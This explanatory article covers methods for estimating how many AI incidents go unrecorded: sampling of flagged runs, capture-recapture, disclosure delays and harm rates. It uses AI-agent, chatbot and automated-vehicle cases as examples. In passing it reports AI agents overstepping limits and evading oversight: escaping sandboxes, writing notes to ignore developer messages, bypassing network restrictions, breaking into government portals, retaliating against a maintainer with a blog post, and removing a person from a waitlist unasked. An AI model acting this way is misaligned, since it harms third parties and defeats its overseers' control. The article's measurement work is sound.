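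The tens of thousands in the table are flagged episodes, stretches of activity that a person or program has marked as possibly problematic. A confirmed incident is one that somebody has examined and found to be real. Mills (2026) reported the figure for Axios in *Scoop*. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, the figure includes failed attempts and some tests that resemble red-teaming, in which developers deliberately push a model to misbehave. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* adds that most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone, though the total could climb much further.

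Such a large number isn't surprising given how much testing these companies do. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* points out that they can run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a small percentage can mean thousands of incidents. In one set of Anthropic's tests, for example, the model Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) in 1.5 percent of runs. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 attempts. But the model had no other way to complete the task in those tests, so we can't apply that rate to ordinary use.

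A single incident can also contain many episodes. One of OpenAI's first six reports concerns a model that wrote notes telling itself to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such notes and reported them as one incident. Dividing the 80 by the tens of thousands therefore doesn't give the share of flags that turn out to be real. The two figures use different units, and the larger one also covers Anthropic.

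#### From a search to an estimate

People can't read all of the logs. OpenAI has about 50 petabytes of records to review and expects the work to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. OpenAI says the review costs more than $500,000 a day, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026). At that rate, three months of review would cost more than $45 million.

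In a practical search for incidents, a program flags suspicious runs and people check them. To estimate the total number of incidents, people also have to check a random sample of the runs the program did not flag. For example, if a developer has a million runs and its program flags 20,000, people would check those 20,000 and a random sample of the other 980,000.

1. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged runs, chosen at random, and confirm 25 incidents. That is 5 percent, which implies about 1,000 incidents among the 20,000.
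2. They read 2,000 of the other 980,000 runs and find 2 incidents. That is only 0.1 percent, but it implies another 980.
3. The estimate is about 1,980, and almost half of those incidents are in runs the program never flagged.

The second step is also the least certain. With only two incidents found, the true number among the unflagged runs could plausibly be from about 120 to 3,500. Narrowing that range takes a lot of work because it means reading many more uneventful runs. A developer that skipped this step would report 1,000 incidents and wouldn't know that it had missed any. Wijk and colleagues used a similar random check on the Hugging Face transcripts.

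The method assumes that the logs are complete, that the reviewers can recognise an incident, and that the search covers every place where one could have happened. OpenAI has had trouble recognising incidents. On 20 September one of its agents got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then found other cases of agents reaching external services by the same route, and that its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of them. In some cases the agent had failed to get the information it was seeking, and OpenAI's process treated that failure as a sign that the agent had never got past the restrictions.

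Developers' searches can also miss incidents because they don't cover every agent run. Anthropic didn't find the false murder tip in Philadelphia until late September, although it came twelve days before the company announced the results of its review, so the tip may well have been outside the 141,000 evaluation runs. Reuters has reported that lawyers discouraged OpenAI's investigators from extending their work on Hugging Face to other incidents, which OpenAI denies. No search by a developer can cover agents that other people run on their own computers, because the developer has no logs of them.

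All of these failures make the count too low. Seetharaman and colleagues report that outsiders also found many of the OpenAI incidents first, including one in which agents took over a mostly defunct German wiki to swap advice on cheating. When outsiders keep finding cases without access to the logs, either the company's search is incomplete or the company has found more than it has published.

### Comparing the record with a fuller source

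When the logs are unavailable, another source may cover the same events more completely. The share of that source's events that also appear in the record estimates the inclusion probability. Dividing the number of recorded events by that share gives an estimate of the total.

Road crashes are the best-studied example. Many drivers settle minor collisions between themselves, so police records miss them. NHTSA has commissioned a telephone survey that asked people about their crashes, including those not reported to the police. The NHTSA report *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 60 percent of crashes that only damage property are never reported to the police, nor are about 32 percent of crashes that injure someone. Almost all fatal crashes are recorded.

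| Worst outcome of the crash | Share the police never hear of | Actual crashes for every 100 on record |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | About 60% | 250 |
| Injury | About 32% | 147 |
| Death | Close to none | About 100 |

Using a single multiplier for all crashes would be badly wrong. In an invented town, police recorded 1,000 crashes with property damage, 300 with injuries and 5 with deaths. Corrected for unreported crashes, the figures are 2,500, 441 and 5, for a total of 2,946, about 2.3 times the recorded total. Multiplying the deaths by 2.3 would add six or seven that never happened. The police record also makes the typical crash look worse than it was, since someone was hurt or killed in 23 percent of the recorded crashes but only 15 percent of the estimated total.

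This method assumes that the fuller source is close to complete. Driver surveys aren't, because people forget small bumps and may not want to mention a crash they caused while drunk. Both sources also have to count the same thing, and drivers may disagree about whether a scratched bumper is a crash. Most importantly, the result applies only to the setting in which it was measured. The 60 percent figure reflects ordinary American drivers' decisions about whether to call the police. It can't be used to scale up companies' reports on automated vehicles, which follow different rules, but it does matter when comparing those reports with police data on human drivers.

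The closest thing to a fuller record of AI agent incidents is what companies tell authorities that can demand answers. California says OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of the 80 or more cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). If so, OpenAI knew of about three incidents for each one it had disclosed.

That ratio is uncertain because it comes from a plaintiff's allegations, which no court has tested. The state complains that OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about the full set of incidents, so it probably couldn't check the figure of 80. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI objects to being singled out but doesn't address the number. If OpenAI's log review is still turning up cases, 80 can't be the true total. The ratio also describes one company's testing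 during an unusual year, when journalists and researchers were looking hard for incidents. A company under less scrutiny may well disclose less.

We don't know how serious the 50 or so undisclosed cases are. The crash figures suggest that most are minor, but a serious crash is hard to miss, while an agent that reads private files may leave nothing its victim would notice. The two incidents that OpenAI rated critical also took months to come to light, so severity is a much weaker guide to which incidents are missing than it is for crashes.

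### Comparing two lists

When every available source is incomplete and none is clearly the fullest, two lists can still be used to estimate the total through capture–recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about a quarter of all the fish.

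Incident catalogues can take the place of the two catches. Let *N* be the unknown number of incidents, *n1* the number in the first catalogue, *n2* the number in the second, and *m* the number in both. The second catalogue includes a share *n2*/*N* of all incidents. If being in the first catalogue makes no difference to an incident's chance of being in the second, then the second should include the same share of the first catalogue's entries:

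*m* / *n1* = *n2* / *N*

Rearranged, this gives the estimate:

**N = n1 × n2 / m**

Suppose the first catalogue has 120 entries, the second has 80, and 30 incidents are in both. The second catalogue contains a quarter of the first one's entries (30 of 120). Its 80 entries should therefore be about a quarter of all incidents, so *N* is 120 × 80 / 30 = 320.

| | In the second catalogue | Not in the second | Total |
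|---|---|---|---|
| In the first catalogue | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Not in the first | 50 | **150 (estimated)** | 200 |
| Total | 80 | 240 | 320 |

The two catalogues contain 170 distinct incidents (120 + 80 − 30), so an estimated 150 are missing from both. Douglas Chapman's standard adjustment for small samples lowers the estimated total from 320 to about 315, with a 95 percent range of roughly 240 to 390. That range accounts only for chance in which incidents each catalogue recorded, and not for errors in the assumptions, several of which are usually wrong for incident catalogues.

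#### When both catalogues read the same newspapers

The formula needs the two lists to be independent. Press-based catalogues are not, because they draw on the same news coverage, and a widely reported incident is likely to appear in both. This inflates the overlap, which makes the estimate too low.

Suppose that 1,000 incidents occurred and newspapers covered 200 of them. The first catalogue picks up 60 percent of the covered incidents and the second independently picks up 40 percent. They again have 120 and 80 entries, but now share 48 (200 × 0.6 × 0.4). The formula gives 120 × 80 / 48 = 200, which is the number the newspapers covered. The other 800 had no chance of being in either catalogue, so they don't affect the calculation. A researcher would conclude that 48 incidents were missing from both catalogues, when the real number was 848.

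In practice the estimate would probably be lower still, since editors of both catalogues are more likely to come across a story that dozens of outlets carried. If that raised the overlap from 48 to 60, the estimate would drop to 160, which is fewer than the number of incidents the newspapers covered. Comparing two catalogues compiled from press reports can at best show how much of the press coverage they missed, so the estimate excludes incidents that only a company's engineers know about.

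Missed matches push the estimate the other way. If a researcher fails to notice that ten pairs of entries describe the same incidents, the overlap in the first example falls from 30 to 20. The estimate rises from 320 to 480, and the estimated number missing doubles from 150 to 300. Matches are easy to miss with agent incidents because public accounts leave out so much. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a review of 59 agent incidents by the company Manifold Security, in which only 12 percent of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. Without such details, a researcher may be unable to tell whether two reports of an agent probing a government website describe the same event.

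The catalogues also have to use the same definition of an incident. If only one includes near misses, those near misses can't appear in both, which inflates the formula's estimate of how many incidents are missing.

#### Could it work for AI incidents?

Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI incidents. The obvious starting point would be the merged catalogue that Allmendinger and colleagues built. Their counts for the OECD's monitor and for the other two catalogues add up to exactly their overall total, so the counts must already exclude duplicates between the monitor and the other two. The number of duplicates they removed is the *m* in the formula, and someone who had it could estimate how much of the press coverage the catalogues missed.

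A better pair of lists would come from different methods of finding incidents, such as a developer's log review and outside researchers' searches of public websites. Suppose OpenAI's list has 80 incidents and outsiders have independently found 20 (an invented figure). The estimated total would be 100 if 16 of those 20 were already on OpenAI's list, and 200 if only 8 were. OpenAI could do this calculation privately, but it would have to use its list as it stood before each outside report arrived, because a case the company added after reading a report would wrongly count as an overlap.

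Even this pair of lists could produce a misleading estimate. Outsiders are good at spotting what agents leave on public sites, while a company's filters may be better at catching activity inside its own network. If each tends to find what the other misses, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. A third list, such as one from insurance claims or victims' security logs, would let a statistician test for some of these dependencies. The estimate would still leave out incidents that had no chance of appearing on any of the three lists.

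### Correcting for disclosure delay

Some missing incidents will eventually appear in the record. We can estimate how many from recent months are still to come, but only if we know how long disclosure usually takes.

Manifold Security keeps a ledger of the 59 incidents mentioned above, in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026. As of 30 October, the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, IT Brew reports. Manifold puts the median from discovery to disclosure at 20 days. The gap suggests that more of the delay typically comes before anyone notices the incident than after, although subtracting one median from the other doesn't give the median time to discovery.

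An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI found out 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September. The prime minister made it public two weeks later. A strict deadline for reporting known incidents could have removed most of the six weeks between OpenAI's discovery and the public announcement, but it would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI knew about the break-in.

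OpenAI's new policy sets deadlines of that kind, allowing six business days for cases that are ready to disclose, twelve for those that need a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases involving third parties, according to Fried and Sabin. These deadlines apply only after someone has found the incident. In one later case, OpenAI discovered on 29 September that its agents had got into a New South Wales government website in June. It had told the state and disclosed the incident publicly by 2 October, according to Bot Mutiny, so nearly all of the delay came before the discovery.

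#### Why the latest months look quiet

If half of all disclosures take more than 70 days, a catalogue will still be missing about half of the incidents from 70 days ago that it will eventually include. It will be missing a much larger share of last week's incidents. The most recent months therefore always look quieter than they were.

Analysts can correct for late reporting by dividing each month's entries by the share of incidents that usually become public in the time since that month. Epidemiologists do the same with disease cases that laboratories report late. In this invented example, 40 incidents happen every month, all of them eventually become public, and someone counts the entries on 30 November.

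| Month of the incident | Average time since, in days | Share usually public by then | Entries so far | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 137 | 80% | 32 | 40 |
| August | 106 | 70% | 28 | 40 |
| September | 76 | 55% | 22 | 40 |
| October | 45 | 35% | 14 | 40 |
| November | 15 | 10% | 4 | 40 |

The corrected figures are flat, but the recorded entries fall by almost 90 percent in four months, and someone who plotted them might credit a new safety measure. The November estimate is very unreliable, though, because each entry that month stands for ten incidents. One more or one fewer entry by chance would have changed the estimate to 50 or 30. Leaving the latest month or two off a chart is often better than correcting them.

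#### Problems with the 70-day median

Manifold's median disclosure delay is the best published figure for agents, but it is probably too short. A ledger dated 30 October can include a September 2026 incident only if it was disclosed within about two months. Incidents from that month that take longer to disclose will be added later and lengthen the median. A better estimate would use only incidents old enough for slow disclosures to have arrived, or adjust statistically for disclosures still to come.

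The median excludes incidents that are never disclosed. If half of all agent incidents are never made public, a correction based on the ledger will estimate only the other half. Manifold also sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject and in which cases it lists. Anyone can check the incident dates in its ledger against public announcements, but it is harder to tell whether another compiler would have picked the same 59 incidents.

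The correction also assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, and 2026 is a poor basis for that assumption. After July, companies searched their old logs and disclosed incidents that might otherwise have stayed hidden, some many months old. Google confirmed on 18 September, only after The Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Such cases lengthen the median delay because companies and reporters looked harder, not because disclosure became slower.

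If companies now disclose incidents faster than they used to, estimates based on past delays will be too high. Suppose that in the example above, 30 percent of November's incidents were public by the end of the month instead of the usual 10 percent. The catalogue would have 12 entries for November, and dividing 12 by the old 10 percent would give an estimate of 120 incidents, three times the true number.

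## Turning counts into rates and trends

A count adjusted for missing and late entries estimates how many harms occurred. It can't show whether the software has become more dangerous, because harms also increase when people use the software more. Measuring a change in danger requires a harm rate, which is the number of harms divided by exposure, or how much the software was used. The exposure has to match the harms in the count.

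### Writing the question first

Mengesha and colleagues recommend defining the question before consulting any catalogue. Their form, called SORT, has four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes the subject to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. SORT adapts a form doctors use to frame clinical questions.

For agents that delete files, the question might be how many runs per month delete a file the user wanted to keep, among all runs of coding agents that have permission to delete files. Unlike a search for "agent deletes files", this wording defines exposure as runs rather than users, excludes agents that can only read files, and counts a run that deletes forty files once.

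The choice of exposure measure can reverse a trend. In an invented example, agents do the same number of runs in both years, but each run lasts six times as long in the second year.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average length of a run | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Runs with a wrongly deleted file | 100 | 300 |
| Per million runs | 100 | 300 |
| Per million hours of work | 600 | 300 |

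The agents became three times as dangerous per run but half as dangerous per hour. Someone deciding whether to start one more run needs the per-run rate, while a company replacing a fixed amount of human work probably needs the hourly rate.

A question can also be too narrow. For a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, a catalogue may hold almost no full matches but many partial ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question needs widening.

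An incomplete record can still give an accurate trend. If a catalogue includes 1 percent of harms in each of two years, both counts are a hundred times too low, but the percentage change between them is still right. The comparison is wrong when the probability of inclusion changes between the years.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues apply the form to conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, included a reply that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They count such a reply as a harm whether or not the person was later injured.

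| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 of its earlier level |

(The paper writes the last calculation as 3 divided by 1.7 instead of 1.7 divided by 3, although its answer of 0.55 is nearly right.) Harmful conversations increased, but relevant conversations increased faster, so a relevant conversation became less likely to be harmful.

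Nobody counted these conversations. The estimate combines company figures, web traffic and several assumptions:

- ChatGPT's weekly users grew in a straight line between the published figures of 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025.
- About 18 percent of them were in the United States, and ChatGPT's share of web traffic shows how many people used other chatbots. This gives 34 million American weekly users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
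- In any week, 0.15 percent of users had a relevant conversation. OpenAI published that figure in October 2025, for its own users, and it covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
- The harmful share of replies was 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October, on every chatbot. These shares come from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

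The last assumption determines the result. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant ones by OpenAI's share of undesired replies, so dividing the first total by the second gives that share back, averaged over the year. If they had overestimated the number of users twofold, correcting the error would halve both totals and leave the ratio at 0.56. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore OpenAI's finding about ChatGPT, applied to other companies' products.

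That extension may overstate the improvement. If ChatGPT had two-thirds of the conversations in 2025 and the other chatbots didn't improve at all, the harmful share would have been about 42 percent instead of 33, and there would have been about 5 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million. The rate would still have fallen, but by less. The totals may also be too high in both years, because OpenAI measured undesired replies in "challenging" conversations and the calculation applies the result to all relevant ones.

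Annual totals also hide what happened within 2025. The same inputs give these weekly figures, with the number of users in July interpolated.

| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American weekly users | 34 million | 165 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations a week | 51,000 | 250,000 | 365,000 |
| Assumed harmful share | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful conversations a week | 31,000 | 150,000 | 29,000 |

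On these assumptions, the number of harmful conversations rose almost fivefold and then fell to slightly below its starting level, while use grew sevenfold. About four-fifths of the harmful conversations in 2025 took place before August. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike that reverses within a single period.

#### The 58.6 percent

The method sorts each result into one of four classes, or declares it unclassifiable.

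| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

The chatbot case is classified as "mitigating", with a weight of 58.6 percent, compared with 31.6 percent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 percent for "escalating". To get these weights, Mengesha and colleagues guessed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then classified many random draws from those ranges.

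The method's final step moves weight into "unclassifiable" whenever the draws disagree about the direction of a trend, so the resulting 58.6 percent is not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. Before that step, the published formulas put harm per conversation clearly lower in about 82 percent of draws. Both numbers depend on the guessed factors, so neither is accurate to a decimal place. The simulation also draws harm and exposure separately, as if they had been measured separately. An error in the number of users therefore widens the range of simulated results, though it would cancel out in the real calculation.

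#### What a few entries did to the catalogue's count

The AI Incident Database's count for the same question rose from 2 harms in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two composite entries. One was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was an assessment of chatbot characters apparently designed to promote harm.

OpenAI's statement is a particularly bad fit because it concerns people who were having a certain kind of conversation, which is the exposure, and the catalogue search counted it as harm. The paper calls the catalogue's rise "directionally consistent" with the main estimate, but this is weak support because both draw on figures that OpenAI released about its users. If only individuals are counted, the catalogue's total rose from two people to six.

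### Harms with no measurable exposure

The method works less well when people cause the harm deliberately. Attackers don't publish their attempts, and failed attacks mostly go unreported, so there is no good count of attempts to divide by. Mengesha and colleagues examined whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms were succeeding more often. In Verizon's annual breach data, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the breached organisations in both years were of unknown size, and the researchers declined to classify the trend.

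They also declined for investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of every kind rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to an official body or a Better Business Bureau, so the number of victims may be about twenty times the number of complaints. If that percentage was the same in both years, the totals would be higher but the trend would not change. We don't know how many scam attempts people received. If attempts doubled while losses rose by half, people were getting better at spotting scams, even though more people lost money.

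### Posts about scheming agents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, also lacked a direct measure of exposure when they searched X for posts about AI scheming. They collected posts that mentioned AI together with words for scheming or shock and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model then discarded the obviously irrelevant posts, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9.

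| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot in which scheming, or something related to it, is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. The evidence may still be partial, the behaviour minor, or the post somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and when the human maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

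The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. The model agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But 52 hand-picked posts are too few to measure a small error rate, which matters because fewer than 1 in 200 screened posts passed. If the model wrongly passed one post in a thousand, it would have added roughly 180 false reports to the 895.

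Such errors would not explain the rise, though. At a steady error rate, false reports would grow only as fast as the number of posts, which rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 in the first 32 days to about 53,450 in the last 32. Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while general complaints about AI rose 1.3-fold. The rise in incidents is also far too large to be due to chance.

#### Why posts are a poor denominator

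Comparing incidents with posts is sensible when nothing better exists, and it rules out the simplest explanation, that people on X were just talking more about scheming. But the number of agent runs could have grown much faster than discussion did. OpenClaw, a free framework for running personal agents, came out in November 2025, early in the study, and several developers released models better suited to agent work over the following months.

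Willingness to post could also have changed in a way that the number of posts doesn't capture. Incidents rose from 0.2 percent of the screened posts in the first month to 0.6 percent in the last. Agents may have behaved worse, or users may have learned to attach the full transcript, which would raise a post's score from 4 to 5 without any change in the agents' behaviour. Each row of this invented table produces the observed rise and is compatible with 1.7 times as much discussion.

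| Agent runs | Harm rate | Inclusion probability | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 times | Unchanged | Unchanged | 4.9 times |
| 2 times | 1.44 times | 1.7 times | 4.9 times |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 times | 2.45 times | 4.9 times |

In the last row, the agents' behavior improved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method can't reliably track changes in how prone models are to scheme, and they list wider use and changed reporting among the possible causes. Developers could narrow down the causes by publishing monthly totals of agent runs.

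#### The jump in July 2026

The Centre now runs this search continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the Observatory counted 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. In one of the Observatory's cases, an OpenClaw agent trying to get its user into a popular gym class in Australia removed another member from the waiting list without being asked, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The agent apologised but couldn't restore the person's place.

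If the Observatory's method stayed the same, the near-doubling returned incidents to their early-spring rate. July's 306 incidents come to 9.9 a day, compared with 10.0 a day over the last 32 days of the earlier study, in February and March. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter and so only a rough guide, describes a peak in March, a decline over the next few months and then the rise in July. The surge in a chart that starts in June therefore disappears if the chart starts in March. The original study also ended at the March high point, which inflates its 4.9-fold rise.

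July was also an unusual month for publicity. Hugging Face announced its intrusion on the 16th, and on the 30th Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă*, relaying a Guardian report, links the Observatory's findings to concern about tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and to calls for pausing development of the most advanced models. A programmer who had just read about runaway agents would be more likely to notice an agent ignoring an instruction and to post about it. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the year's cases, and they are the people most likely to follow such news.

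Daily counts could test this explanation. If the rise began in the first days of July, the coverage can't have started it. If it began after the 16th, and many of the new posts described events from weeks earlier, attention probably accounts for much of it. More people were presumably using agents in July than in June, which could also explain some of the rise.

Other catalogues don't settle the matter. The OECD's monitor recorded the news about July as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, so one "incident" there stands for more than 300. Another entry, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), combines separate events at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot. Atherton reports that the AI Incident Database added 109 incident IDs from February to April and 148 in the next three months. This 36 percent rise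 is based on the dates when editors added the entries, and some of the events were older.

### Automated vehicles

Crash data for automated vehicles come much closer to a real harm rate, because companies have to report crashes under the federal order and miles driven are a natural measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues ask how many crashes with injury or property damage there are per million miles on American public roads. They include cars that can drive themselves in at least some conditions and exclude those with only driver assistance.

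| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million |
| Reports per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |

Reports nearly doubled, but the rate fell by about 42 percent. The method gives "mitigating" a weight of 91 percent in this case, far more than for chatbots, because the harm figures here are direct counts.

The miles are less certain. The federal order doesn't require companies to report them, so Mengesha and colleagues started from an industry association's estimates, which end in May 2025. For the rest of that year, they took the totals that Waymo, the largest operator, had announced on X and scaled them up to the whole industry. They did this with two estimates of Waymo's share, 49 percent based on miles and 68 percent based on crash reports, and averaged the results. Using 49 percent alone gives a rate of about 4.4 for 2025, and 68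 percent gives about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the rate fell under either assumption, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

The two shares shouldn't be used interchangeably. Taken at face value, they imply that Waymo filed more than twice as many reports per mile as the rest of the industry. This is poor evidence that its cars drive worse, because Waymo may drive on busier streets or report minor contacts more thoroughly.

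The $1,000 minimum for reporting minor crashes also took effect in June 2025, midway through the comparison. For the rate to have stayed at 9.4, the 2025 data would need about 740 more reports. To account for all of them, the new minimum would have had to exclude more than half of the crashes in the second half of the year. That seems unlikely, though it may well have excluded some. Comparing only crashes with injuries would avoid the problem.

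#### Comparing them with human drivers

A falling crash rate doesn't show that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers. To compare the two, the analyst needs a human crash rate measured on the same terms, which means correcting police rates for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police learn of about 40 percent of crashes that only damage property and 68 percent of crashes that injure someone. The crash rates in this example are invented and given per million miles.

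| Worst outcome | Automated vehicles | Humans, police records | Humans, corrected | Automated vehicles against the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20% lower |
| Injury | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.47 | 46% lower |

The automated vehicles seem to have twice as many property-damage crashes as human drivers before the correction, and fewer after it. But this result is weak because it depends heavily on one survey estimate. If the police hear of half of these crashes, the corrected human rate is 4.0 and the difference disappears. If they hear of 30 percent, the human rate is 6.7 and the automated vehicles' rate is 40 percent lower. Crashes serious enough to set off an airbag or put someone in hospital are a better basis for comparison because both records are likely to include them, though there are fewer of them.

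A driverless taxi company chooses its cities and can keep its cars off the road in bad weather, while a national average for human drivers includes icy country roads at night. The fair comparison is with people driving in the same areas under the same conditions. Human averages also include drunk and very inexperienced drivers. Those drivers should be counted when estimating what happens if automated cars replace the present mix of drivers, but not when judging whether the software drives better than a careful adult.

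Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead when they count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for automated taxis. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, although two vehicles crashed. When an automated taxi collides with a human driver, the taxi's crash is added to its company's total. Dividing police-recorded crashes by all miles driven can therefore make human drivers look up to twice as safe as they would if they were measured the way the taxi is. Counting crashed vehicles for both groups fixes this. Counting only crashes that the software caused is harder, because someone has to assign blame and the company usually holds the best evidence.

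Under-reporting is barely an issue for deaths, but automated vehicles have still driven relatively few miles. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles. Automated vehicles that were exactly as dangerous would have had about two in the 187 million miles they drove in 2025, with a 15 percent chance of having none.

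## Whether unrecorded harms make the risk greater

A record of crashes may include nearly every death but fewer than half of the scraped bumpers. Whether unrecorded harms make the risk greater therefore depends on whether we measure risk by the number of events, the total harm, or the likelihood of the worst outcome.

No record of autonomous software is complete, so even after duplicates and legends are removed, the true number of events is almost always higher than the recorded number. This doesn't settle the other two questions. Total harm may be almost the same as the recorded total or many times greater, depending on which events are missing.

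### One record, three answers

In this invented example, an agent causes 10,000 mild events and 100 severe ones in a year. A severe event does 100 times as much harm as a mild one and is 50 times as likely to be recorded.

| | Events | Harm per event | True harm | Chance of being recorded | Entries | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Severe | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 50% | 50 | 5,000 |
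| Total | 10,100 | | 20,000 | | 150 | 5,100 |

The record contains 150 events with an average harm of 34, but there were actually 10,100 events with an average harm of about 2. The actual number of events was 67 times the recorded number, the total harm was 3.9 times the recorded total, and there were twice as many severe events as were recorded.

Using one of these multipliers for a different question gives very wrong results. If only one event in 67 was recorded, multiplying every recorded figure by 67 gives the right number of events. But it also gives a total harm of about 343,000, which is 17 times too high, and more than 3,300 severe events when there were 100.

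The correction for total harm depends on the share of the harm that was recorded, rather than the share of the events:

**share of harm recorded = recorded harm / true harm = 5,100 / 20,000 = 25.5%**

The 3.9 is 1 divided by 25.5 percent, the share of the harm that was recorded. That share is much larger than the 1.5 percent of events that were recorded because severe events caused half of the harm, and the record contains half of the severe events.

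Now suppose that only 10 percent of severe events are recorded and everything else stays the same.

| | 50% of severe events recorded | 10% of severe events recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 150 | 110 |
| Average harm per entry | 34 | 10 |
| Number of events understated by | 67 times | 92 times |
| Total harm understated by | 3.9 times | 18 times |
| Severe events understated by | 2 times | 10 times |

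The agent is as dangerous as before, but its record looks better because it has fewer entries and a much lower average harm. The multiplier for the number of events rises by about a third, while the multipliers for total harm and severe events grow almost fivefold. Anyone estimating total harm should therefore focus mostly on finding out how often severe events are missed.

Even in the 10 percent case, the average recorded event is five times as harmful as the average event overall. So a record can exaggerate the harm of the average event and still greatly understate the total harm. The average recorded event would be milder than the average event overall only if severe events were less likely to be recorded than mild ones. In this example, severe events would need a less than 1 percent chance of being recorded.

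If the agent did 10 million runs that year, one run in 100,000 ended in a severe event. If the record held only half of the severe events, the rate would appear to be one in 200,000, and if it held a tenth, one in a million. Correcting the record changes the estimated chance of the worst known kind of event, but it doesn't show whether an event with a harm of 10,000 could happen.

### When severe events go missing

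Severe events are usually more likely to be recorded, as with road crashes. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on workplace safety, notes that most computer failures injure nobody and that failures become public only when they are of general interest. But in several circumstances, severe events could realistically have a low chance of being recorded.

Concealment can keep severe harms out of the record, because a company has the most to gain from hiding its worst events. A company may also hide only the worst part of an event, as Cruise did when it left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its crash report. Secrecy can have a similar effect without any wrongdoing. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that terrorism-related incidents, which governments suppress for national security reasons, have only a moderate chance of reaching a public database.

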